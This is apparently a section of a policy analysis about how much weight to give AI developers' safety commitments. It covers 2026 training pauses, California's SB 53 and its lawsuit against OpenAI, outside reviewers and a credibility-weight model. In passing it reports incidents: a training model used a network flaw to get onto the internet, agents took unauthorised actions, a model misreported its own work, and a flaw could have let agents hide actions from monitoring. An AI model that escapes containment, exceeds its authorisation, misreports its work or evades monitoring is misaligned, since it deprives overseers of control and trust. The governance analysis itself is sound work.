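A list of breaches is an incomplete record, because developers also paused or cancelled work several times in 2026, even though this set them back somewhat. The details of the August pauses come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it practise tasks and rewarding it for success.

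| Restraint | What came before it | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, and its largest planned run on hold until August 28 | The Hugging Face break-in | Probably not, since OpenAI had rated no model Critical |
| Anthropic, August: several weeks' pause in higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, and a halt to external cybersecurity tests | Incidents in which its models reached outside systems | No |
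| OpenAI, September: pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | A research model got onto the internet | Arguably, for any model rated Critical |
| OpenAI, September: GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Poor results in internal tests | Arguably, on its critics' reading |

Neither of the two duties to delay in Anthropic's policy applied in August, so Anthropic paused without having promised to.

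OpenAI's September pause followed an incident on September 20. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a model in training, which was supposed to work offline, used a network flaw to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It announced the wider pause on September 25.

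OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards even while a Critical model is in development, and an escape is good evidence that the company didn't have them. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical three weeks earlier, so there is a fair case that the company had to stop in Astra's case. For other models, the pause went beyond what the framework required.

*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after cutting off internet access and setting teams of AI agents to look for ways out. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. The pause had lasted between six and eleven days. OpenAI didn't disclose the restart until October 23, so for three weeks an outsider would have listed the pause as ongoing when it had already ended. Anyone scoring a pause needs to ask when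 it ended as well as when it began.

Outsiders also have to rely partly on OpenAI's word that it has fixed known flaws. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, described weaknesses they had found earlier in the year during a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two reviewers hadn't verified this.

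OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is the clearest case of a company giving up a product. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in tests the model went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", but didn't say that the Preparedness Framework had required the decision. However, critics in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute read the framework as requiring protection against misalignment in any model this capable of cyberattacks, and the shelved model's faults were forms of misalignment.

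OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because customers won't keep paying for an assistant that misreports its own work. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier, was more likely than older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Because the bar Jain referred to isn't public, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 fell short of a fixed standard or OpenAI had raised the standard after releasing Astra.

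The delay was short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, between two and a half and seven weeks after the cancelled model would have. That is still a significant loss of time in such a close race. To see whether OpenAI used the time to fix the problem, a reader could compare the new model's results with those in the GPT-6 Astra system card, which has sections on obeying restrictions and deceiving users.

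These cases are good evidence that both companies will accept some delay after something has gone wrong, but weaker evidence that written promises cause the delay, since the clearest examples are pauses nobody had promised. Someone relying on a promise who had put the chance of an unpromised pause at 10% should now put it higher, which leaves less room for the promise to make a pause more likely.

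### Promises never tested and breaches never seen

One bias in any score built from such a record comes from promises that haven't come due. For more than a year, someone could have listed OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level among those it hadn't broken, although nothing had happened that could break it. Suppose a developer has made ten promises, of which six have never come due, three were kept and one was broken. Counting unbroken promises gives a score of nine out of ten, but the developer kept only three of the four that were tested.

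Even 75% may be too high a forecast for the other six. Promises to stop apply only to the most dangerous models, so they tend to fall due last and cost the most. A good record of publishing reports on time is weak evidence that a company would give up a year's revenue.

Some of OpenAI's untested promises now apply. *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), an article on the Russian-language technology site InfoCity, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters. These safeguards exist, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are sufficient for a release, so this promise has moved from "not yet tested" to "impossible to tell".

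The second bias favours secretive developers, because outsiders can count only the breaches that come to light. If a candid developer commits ten breaches and reveals 80% of them, outsiders count eight. If a secretive developer commits twenty and only 20% come to light, they count four. A ranking by known breaches would put the secretive developer ahead although it committed twice as many.

Nobody knows what share of each developer's lapses becomes public, but the shares clearly differ. The public knows about Anthropic's late round of tests in 2024 only because the company reported it. OpenAI has reviewed its models' activity since July and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. A rival that never carried out such a review would have almost nothing to report. Bonta, who counts 80 known incidents at OpenAI, complains that the company's lack of transparency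 still hides the true extent of its violations. He may be right, and OpenAI may also be more open than some of its competitors.

One partial remedy is to compare developers only on promises they can't break in secret. Anyone can see that a framework is missing, that a system card is late or that a published score exceeds a published limit. Such promises mostly concern paperwork, though, and a company can keep them while protecting its model weights poorly. Checking the rest requires access to a company's internal evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's law as an attempt to provide that access by letting companies design their own safeguards while government bodies verify their claims. The report adds that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity to do such evaluations.

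## Checking who can hold the developer to its word

A recipient who finds that a developer has broken a promise will want to know whether anyone can force the developer to comply or penalize it. Developers can also avoid a promise by rewriting it before it falls due, and most existing checks do nothing to prevent that.

| Check | What sets it off | Who can act | Cost to the developer | Can it stop a revision? |
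|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer breaks its own framework, misses a report or misleads the public | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws | Deceptive or dangerous conduct | The attorney general, in the current case | $2,500 per violation, lost profits, court orders | Only through a court order |
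| EU AI Act | The developer fails to meet the Act's requirements | EU officials | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | It limits how far a revision can go |
| Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | A heavily redacted report on a highly capable model, or a request from the Trust | The reviewers | Public criticism | No |
| Anthropic's board | A proposed change to the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | A refusal | Yes |
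| Whistleblowing | Staff see a danger or a breach | Staff, then managers or the state | An investigation | No |
| Reputation | Any retreat that people notice | Customers, staff, legislators, rivals | Lost trust | Only if the developer fears the reaction |

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law applies in full to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the risks of models used only inside the company. But the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, a developer could probably meet the duty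 to describe its approach to outside testing by writing that it seldom uses any.

The developer can also change the framework. It must review the text at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no test for a good justification.

Suppose a framework promises outside testing before every release, and the developer wants to release a model on June 10 without that testing. If it releases the model anyway, it breaks its framework and risks a fine. If it amends the framework on June 9, releases the model the next day and publishes the amendment by July 9, it seems to have complied. For up to a month, customers could be relying on a promise that no longer exists. The attorney general might argue that leaving the old text online was misleading. The developer would have to disclose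 how far outside evaluators were involved by the day of release, so an attentive reader would notice that something had changed. Anthropic's own rule is stricter because it requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

The required justification is still useful because, as Stelling and colleagues found, outsiders can't easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from a weaker commitment without change logs and reasons. California now requires large developers to give reasons, and a materially false reason could itself lead to a fine.

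Only the attorney general can sue for these fines, so a customer who relied on a broken promise can't use this part of the law. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered in full, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest it is a negligible share. The total depends on how a court would count violations. Six months without promised monitoring might be one violation or about 180, and Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

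A recipient also has to find out which document the fines apply to. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy may meet some regulatory requirements but isn't designed to cover them all. The two documents also need different definitions of catastrophe. The law's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, while the policy is about existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A lawyer could argue that the voluntary policy also fits the statute's broad definition of a framework, but a recipient can't count on that argument winning. The state is even less likely to be able to fine Anthropic for missing the dated goals in its Roadmap.

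The ban on misleading statements is broader than the duty to follow a framework. It covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, wherever the developer makes them, so a blog post could qualify. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. A company that sincerely promised to pause in 2023 and changed its mind in 2026 would therefore have a good defence, unlike one that claimed to be monitoring its models when it knew it wasn't.

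Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, because legislators limited several categories to incidents that do actual harm. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even then, the public wouldn't see the report, because the office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. The office must also keep confidential the summaries that large developers send it about the risks of their internal models.

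### California's case against OpenAI

The state's lawsuit of November 16, 2026 is the best evidence so far of how legal enforcement works in practice. It claims that OpenAI broke unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about safety, and that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. Both claims rely on general laws that are not specific to AI. These laws let a state act on safety assurances that a company gave voluntarily.

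The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that the 80 incidents the state counts are the company's own reports of losing control of its agents, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on any of the claims.

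The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each customer who read a misleading statement as a separate violation. Either way, the other remedies probably matter more. The state is also asking for the profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct, and for an injunction, a court order to change its behaviour. OpenAI couldn't rewrite that order the way it can rewrite its own framework.

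Getting this far took four months. The attorney general announced a formal investigation in August, and the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that he served a subpoena at the end of September. The state complains that OpenAI answered with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has dealt with the office constructively. If a state that can issue subpoenas has this much trouble learning what happened, a customer or journalist will usually do worse.

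The enforcer may also have a financial stake in the industry it polices. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the AI industry brought $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026. About half was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and in budget projections the money helps turn the state's deficit into a surplus. California sued anyway, which is some evidence that it will enforce the rules despite that stake. But it sued after a break-in that made headlines around the world, and it might not sue over a late report.

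### Whether fines reward vaguer promises

If a state fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, a cautious lawyer will advise them to promise less. Suppose a developer promises to test every three months. If each of the four yearly rounds has a 10% chance of running late, and each delay draws the full $1 million fine, the promise costs an average of $400,000 a year. Promising to test "regularly" would cost almost nothing in fines, and the law gives developers no offsetting credit for being precise.

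That incentive is probably small. A company that earns billions is unlikely to rewrite its safety policy to save $400,000. If the fines are too small to make a developer keep an expensive promise, they are probably also too small to be its main reason for not making one. Bad publicity from an official finding might matter more, but precise promises carried that risk before California passed its law.

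The record doesn't show much effect yet. Frameworks were already vague, and Anthropic replaced several precise rules with general ones in October 2024, almost a year before SB 53 passed. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework with these laws in mind, yet the risk tiers it promises there are easier to check than much of its voluntary framework. The next version will be a good test, because the Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking that promise. If OpenAI drops the tiers without replacing them with something equally precise, the worry will seem much more justified.

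Legislators can reduce the problem by setting minimum requirements. In the EU, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must then give the AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria. A developer can still revise its framework, but a version that no longer meets the criteria would not satisfy the Code. The Act also allows fines for developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, which is large enough to weigh against the profit from an early release.

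New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, and audits under Illinois's SB 315 don't begin until 2028. Both give a recipient deciding in December 2026 reason to expect better evidence later, but neither is a reason to trust a developer now. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it or where it directly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

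### Outside reviewers

The roughly annual compliance review in Anthropic's policy covers procedure, so it could catch a missing Risk Report but probably not a poor one. External reviewers examine the substance of Risk Reports by assessing the reasoning, listing their disagreements and judging the redactions. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Neither the reviewers nor their organisation may have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers.

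These rules are good, but Anthropic rarely has to hold the review they govern. A review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one or if a heavily redacted report covers a model past the automated-research threshold. Because Anthropic's November declaration was based on models it expected to build, the second condition may not apply until a Risk Report covers one of them. Williams and Freund call the conditions narrow and say that until they are met, Anthropic is in effect assessing itself.

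The review also comes late. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy day to day, approve the report and make the decisions that depend on it. They then send it to the board and the Trust, and reviewers receive it up to a week later. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, so the public could learn of a serious objection more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust see the report. It may also divide the sections among several reviewers, so there may be no single outsider who has read the whole argument.

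Anthropic says it doesn't do more because no well-established organisations exist for this work. Williams and Freund accept that this may be true, but reply that the company could help create such organisations by committing to use them. A new auditing organisation can hire staff much more confidently if it knows it will have a customer.

Embedded evaluators could solve the timing problem, since they would work inside the company while decisions were still open. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring them in, and OpenAI said it would do the same. By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive had outlined their access, but the company had not yet delivered its promised proposal on their pay and independence. Until those terms exist, a recipient can't give the pledges much weight. An evaluator the developer can dismiss at will may hesitate to publish bad news. Anthropic also made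 its pledge after the current version of its policy took effect, so it could drop the pledge without amending the policy.

Even an evaluator with full access couldn't stop a revision unless the developer gave it that power. Without that power, it could at most tell the public what the old rule would have required, which would be valuable if the public heard this before the change.

Other outside checks are weaker. The leading developers have signed an agreement to develop AI responsibly, organised by the White House, but it is nonbinding (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

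### Boards, trusts and staff

Under Anthropic's policy, only the board can refuse a revision. It has to consult the Trust but doesn't need its consent, though the Trust can withhold approval from some Risk Reports. The board has approved every revision so far, including the one that dropped the pause pledge. It may have improved some drafts or rejected others in private, but there is no public record of it rejecting one.

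The Responsible Scaling Officer's job combines roles that an auditor would normally separate. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees its implementation and receives reports of breaches. Anthropic partly corrects for this by letting staff report breaches to another executive, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports. The company must tell the board about any confirmed serious breach, but it only "may" tell the public.

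Most developers have promised less. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on whether they provide for a dedicated executive in charge of risk. Anthropic got 75%, three companies got 25% for mentioning something similar, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides on changes, so the person the commitments constrain most has control over revising them. Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board's approval before a company deploys models above a certain capability, which would take little effort and make it harder for directors to say later that they hadn't known.

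Staff can report a developer's conduct when its directors won't act. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish safety staff for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

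The protection has two large gaps. It covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents. An ordinary engineer has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. It also doesn't cover telling a journalist. Anthropic goes somewhat further by promising not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. NPR reports that California accuses OpenAI of discouraging its employees from speaking up, which the state has yet to prove. Some have spoken anyway, and the complaint quotes a warning from current and former staff about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

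None of these channels is much use against a revision. If the company skips a promised test, an employee can report a breach, but not if the company deleted the promise first. The employee can still warn of a danger, but has to show that it is specific and substantial, which is much harder than pointing to a commitment the company ignored.

### What a developer loses by backing down

Where no law or director can stop a developer from breaking its word, its main reason to keep it is what it would lose otherwise. Economists and political scientists call a promise or action a costly signal if someone who didn't mean it would have too much to lose by it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) applies the idea to AI and distinguishes four kinds of cost. A developer can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can give up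 something it will never recover, such as the revenue from a cancelled model. It can take on a cost that is spread over time, as Anthropic does when it commits to a Risk Report every few months. Or it can spend money up front that it may later recoup, for example by funding safety research that also improves its products.

Most staged commitments tie the developer's hands, so they cost nothing until the developer backs down. Let G be what it gains from being believed, L what it loses by backing down, and q the chance that the promise ever falls due. A developer that never intends to keep its word expects

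gain from bluffing = G − q × L

Suppose, using invented figures, that a promise is worth 10 to the developer in goodwill and lighter regulation, and that L is what the developer loses if it breaks the promise when it falls due. If the promise is certain to fall due, like a dated goal, the developer expects to lose more than it gains from an insincere promise whenever L is above 10. If a threshold commitment has only a 20% chance of falling due, L has to exceed 50. A developer therefore risks less by making insincere promises about unlikely dangers, though these are often the promises people care about most.

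An L large enough to deter bluffers may still be too small to make a sincere developer keep its promise. When the promise falls due, the developer compares L with the cost of keeping it. If halting costs 200 and backing down costs 60, even a sincere developer has a reason to back down, as in Kydland and Prescott's patent example. A promise to halt is fully credible only if L exceeds the cost of halting, which could be enormous for a leading AI company. Raising L also has a drawback because, as Karnofsky points out, a costly rule tempts a company to conclude that its threshold hasn't been reached.

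Nobody has measured L for an AI developer, but the end of Anthropic's pause pledge gives some idea. Some people trusted the company less, though Williams and Freund came to accept the change. The company wasn't fined, since the policy allowed the revision. The loss seems to have been real, but concentrated among people who follow these documents closely and much smaller than what the company would have lost by stopping development for years. Similarly, forecasters marked down governments that missed the targets in their budget plans, while voters hardly noticed.

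Recipients can raise L themselves. A large customer could write a safeguard into its contract, with a right to leave or a refund if the developer weakens it. The developer would then lose money by revising the promise as well as breaking it, and the loss wouldn't depend on anyone remembering the original wording. Few individuals have that much bargaining power, but governments and banks buying AI services probably do.

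### An escape clause or an open right to revise

Developers need some way out of promises that turn out to be mistaken. They can write an escape clause or keep a general right to change the text, and the two have very different effects on L. A developer that uses an escape clause when its conditions hold has kept its word and should lose little trust. If it abandons the rule when those conditions don't hold, everyone can see that it has backed down. With a general right to change the text, every retreat is within the rules, so critics have to argue about motives.

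Anthropic's old policy contained a pledge to pause and a footnote that allowed an exception if rivals were careless. To use the exception, Anthropic would have had to invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation. The footnote set no date or event that would restore the safeguard. Anthropic never had to test the exception, because when it wanted to be free of the pledge, it rewrote the policy, which it could do whatever its rivals had done.

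An escape clause therefore does little to bind a developer that can avoid it by revising the commitment. The developer would also have to limit its right to revise. It could promise that any weaker rule will take effect only after 90 days' public notice, or that the text in force when it starts training a model will govern that model until release. The May 2025 change to Anthropic's security standard, made eight days before a launch, would have broken either promise. Stronger rules could still take effect at once. A suspended safeguard could return automatically after six months unless someone other than the chief executive, such as the Trust, agreed to extend the suspension.

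A developer might object that 90 days is a long time in AI and that it may find a rule actively harmful. That is a fair reason for an emergency exception, provided the developer has to announce when it uses it, but a much weaker reason for letting the developer change any promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

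## Deciding how far to discount a commitment

Few recipients can get a developer to limit its right to revise a promise, so most have to decide how much weight to give the promise as it stands. It would help to know how much weight other people give such promises. Pollsters often ask whether people trust AI companies, but there is hardly any evidence on whether people believe a particular promise.

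### Distrust in the polls

In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Other polls, which asked different questions, found more distrust. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, lists an August 2023 YouGov poll in which 82% of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate themselves. In Anthropic's own survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make the decisions about how AI is developed and used.

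After the break-in at Hugging Face, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026 found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards.

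Pew's 59% is a share of people and doesn't measure how much any of them doubts a given promise, so turning it into a discount of 0.59 would be a mistake. If the 59% would give a promise a weight of 0.3 and everyone else 0.8, the average weight is about 0.5. If the 59% would give it only 0.1, the average falls to about 0.4. Someone who distrusts AI companies in general may still expect Anthropic to publish its next Risk Report on time, because publishing it takes little effort and anyone can check whether it appears.

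People's answers also seem to depend partly on their politics. Between 2024 and 2026, the share lacking confidence in the companies fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats, although both groups were judging the same companies. Pew Research Center finished its interviews on February 23, 2026, the day before Anthropic's policy without the pause pledge took effect, so the survey can't show whether removing the pledge changed anyone's mind.

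Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) came a little closer to the question by asking adults whom they trusted more to determine whether a model is safe. But the answers show only relative trust, since someone who trusts the government more than a company may still trust neither.

Nobody seems to have published a study of how far investors, customers or employees discount a specific promise by an AI developer. Such a study wouldn't be hard to do. A researcher could copy the method End and Hong used for budget targets, and ask a panel how likely a developer is to adopt a safeguard, shortly before the developer promises it and again shortly afterwards.

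### One prediction market and some recollections

A prediction market that thezvi describes comes closest to measuring how far to discount a commitment. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, had said there was a substantial chance that the company's commitments would force it to pause. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, opened a market on that claim. By April 2026 the market's probability was about 0%.

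That price isn't a credibility weight of zero, because Anthropic had removed the pledge by then and little was left that could force a pause. Even an earlier price would have combined the chance that a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready with the chance that Anthropic then kept its word, since the commitments could force a pause only if both happened. Someone who put the first chance at 20% and the second at 50% would have priced the market at 10%, well below their confidence in the pledge.

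The people thezvi quotes had trusted the pledge to very different degrees. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, says he never gave the policy "the faintest, tiniest credence". Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, says he had been fairly open about thinking the company was unlikely to pause alone. He also concedes that he and many other employees had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were.

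These recollections date from after the pledge had gone, when it is easy to remember having been sceptical. But Thomas adds one checkable fact, that early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely visible to staff as early as January 2025. The public learned of the change 13 months later. An engineer who accepted a job in the summer of 2025 because of the pledge could have made a much better estimate of whether it would last by asking her future colleagues if anyone was planning to rewrite it.

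### How people judge leaders who back down

Political scientists have much better evidence on the related question of how much support a leader loses by breaking a public commitment. They call this loss an audience cost and measure it by giving randomly chosen groups of people different versions of the same story.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, ran experiments within opinion surveys. People read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the US president said that America would stay out, and it did. In another, he threatened to send troops and then didn't. America stayed out in both versions, but approval of the president was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The drop in approval was larger when he had escalated further before backing down.

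In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues extended this design to a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. They recruited 2,226 Americans online in 2014 and divided them into six groups. Two groups also read that the president had received new information and that military experts agreed with his change of course.

| What the president said and did | Approval | Approval with new information |
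|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out, stayed out | 51% | |
| Threatened to use force, stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Threatened to use force, used it | 53% | |
| Promised to stay out, used force | 41% | 51% |

Abandoning a threat lowered the president's popularity by 22 points, and abandoning a promise to stay out lowered it by 12. New information more than offset the penalty for abandoning the threat, leaving the president 14 points more popular than if he had promised to stay out from the start. It also removed nearly all of the penalty for abandoning the promise, and the remaining two-point gap could easily be chance.

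An earlier experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) also found that people excuse a retreat when it is justified by new information. According to Levy and colleagues, 39% of people in that study approved of a president who made a threat and then backed down, citing new information, compared with 33% for one who had stayed out all along. The six-point difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the explanation removed the penalty for backing down than that it increased approval.

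A developer that promises to halt and then carries on is most like the president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. People punished that reversal less than backing down from a threat. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may have understood the promise as applying only for now, while the threat had an exact trigger. If that is the reason, people would punish a developer more for abandoning a precise threshold commitment than for abandoning a general promise to be careful.

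The results apply only loosely to companies. The researchers told people that new information had arrived and that the experts agreed, whereas a developer writes its own explanation, which outsiders often can't check. Everyone in the experiments knew about the promise and the reversal, but most people who use an AI model have never read its developer's safety framework. The experiments also measured approval of an imaginary president, which may be a poor guide to whether a bank will cancel a contract.

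The biggest difference is that the president in these stories breaks his word after the moment to act has come, while AI developers more often change the promise beforehand. Neither experiment had a group that read about a president who withdrew a threat before anyone tested it. People might forgive an early withdrawal more readily, or they might not notice it.

An audience cost also doesn't show whether a leader will keep a promise. Trager notes in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz didn't compare what a leader loses by backing down with what the leader loses by going to war, and whether a developer keeps a promise to halt depends on the same kind of comparison. The experiments therefore help only in deciding how much weight to give reputation when estimating whether a developer will keep its word. They suggest giving it little weight when the developer can point to something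 new, as developers nearly always do.

### Estimating the weight

Without a measured discount to borrow, a recipient has to build one:

1. Start with the share of comparable promises that developers or governments have kept.
2. Update that share with the developer's own record.
3. Multiply by the chance that the promise will still be in force when it falls due.
4. Adjust for any enforcement that the record doesn't already reflect.

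Suppose a developer much like Anthropic promises a safeguard that falls due in two years. The companies that made promises to the White House scored 53% on average, and governments' large budget plans did better than that, so one half is a reasonable, slightly cautious start. The recipient also has to decide how easily the developer's record should change her mind. She could treat her starting figure as worth four past promises, two kept and two broken. Statisticians call this a Beta(2,2) prior, and the arithmetic for updating it is simple:

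chance of keeping the promise = (2 + goals met) ÷ (4 + goals judged)

Judged leniently, Anthropic has met four of five dated goals, not counting the easy one of starting its security research. The raw score of 80% would be too high an estimate because five goals are so few. Adding two met goals and two missed ones to the count gives (2 + 4) ÷ (4 + 5), or 0.67.

For the third step, she needs to know how often the developer rewrites its policy and how often a rewrite removes a promise of this kind. Anthropic published its first version on September 19, 2023 and had made two major rewrites by December 1, 2026, about 38 months later. At that pace she should expect 1.25 rewrites in the next two years. The pause pledge survived the first rewrite and disappeared in the second, so she could give each new rewrite a 50% chance of removing the clause. That makes 0.625 expected removals. If rewrites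 come at random but at a steady average rate, the chance of no removal is

e^(−0.625) = 0.54

Multiplying 0.67 by 0.54 gives 0.36, so the developer has slightly better than a one-in-three chance of keeping this promise as written, although it meets most of its goals.

If she uses all six goals whose original dates have passed, the lenient record is five out of six. Her estimate of the chance that the promise is kept rises to 7 ÷ 10, or 0.70, and the product to 0.37. With so short a record, the 0.70 could plausibly be anything from 0.45 to 0.90, which puts the product between 0.24 and 0.48 even if her estimate of the revision risk is exactly right.

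The product is a credibility weight only if the safeguard would never have appeared without the promise. Otherwise she needs a fourth number. Let d be the chance that the developer keeps the promise if it is still in force, s the chance that it is still in force, and b the chance that the developer would have introduced the safeguard anyway. If a rewrite removes the promise, she is back to b, so the overall chance of getting the safeguard is

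s × d + (1 − s) × b

Putting this into the formula for the credibility weight gives

w = s × (d − b) ÷ (1 − b)

If b is 0.2, the weight falls from 0.37 to 0.33. If b is 0.5, it falls to 0.21.

In the last step, she should change only the numbers the enforcement would affect. SB 53's fines apply to breaches but not to revisions, so they can raise d but not s. A contract that penalises both breaches and revisions should raise both d and s.

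The table starts from the current record, with b at zero, and changes one assumption at a time. The figures come from unrounded numbers, so multiplying the columns sometimes gives a slightly different product.

| Assumption | Kept if still in force | Still in force when due | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current record, due in two years | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Start from four promises kept and one broken | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
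| Start from one promise kept and four broken | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Due in one year | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Each rewrite has a 25% chance of removing the promise | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Each rewrite has a 75% chance of removing it | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Rewrites come twice as often | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Fines cut the chance of a breach by a tenth | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| A contract cuts the chance of a breach by 30% and halves the chance of removal | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

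The weight a commitment gets depends most on the chance that it will be revised, and that estimate has the least evidence behind it. Two rewrites are a very small sample, and basing the removal rate on the pause pledge probably makes it too high, since people remember that pledge because Anthropic dropped it. A recipient who has only an hour should use it to find out how and when the developer may change the text.

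When a developer has announced a rewrite, the discount should be based on that rewrite instead of the average rate of past rewrites. OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August 2026. If that rewrite has a 50% chance of removing a clause, s for that clause can't be higher than 0.5, however rarely OpenAI has rewritten the framework before.

New results will change the weight less than people might expect. Three of Anthropic's goals reach their original dates on January 1, 2027, and it has already completed one of them, the red-teaming goal. Leaving aside the policy proposal due in December, the lenient record would be eight out of nine if Anthropic meets the other two, giving a weight of 0.41, and six out of nine if it misses both, giving a weight of 0.33.

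### Counting the same risk twice

A strict score counts a goal as missed if the developer postponed it, so the score already includes the risk of revision. Anthropic's strict record of four out of six gives d = 0.60. Multiplying that by 0.54 gives 0.32 instead of 0.37, and the whole difference comes from penalizing Anthropic twice for postponing one security project.

Using the strict score alone and skipping the third step would err in the other direction, because those six goals all fell due within about seven months of publication, leaving much less time for revision than a two-year promise does. Someone who needs the safeguard by the original date should use the lenient score for d and count a postponement as a removal when estimating s.

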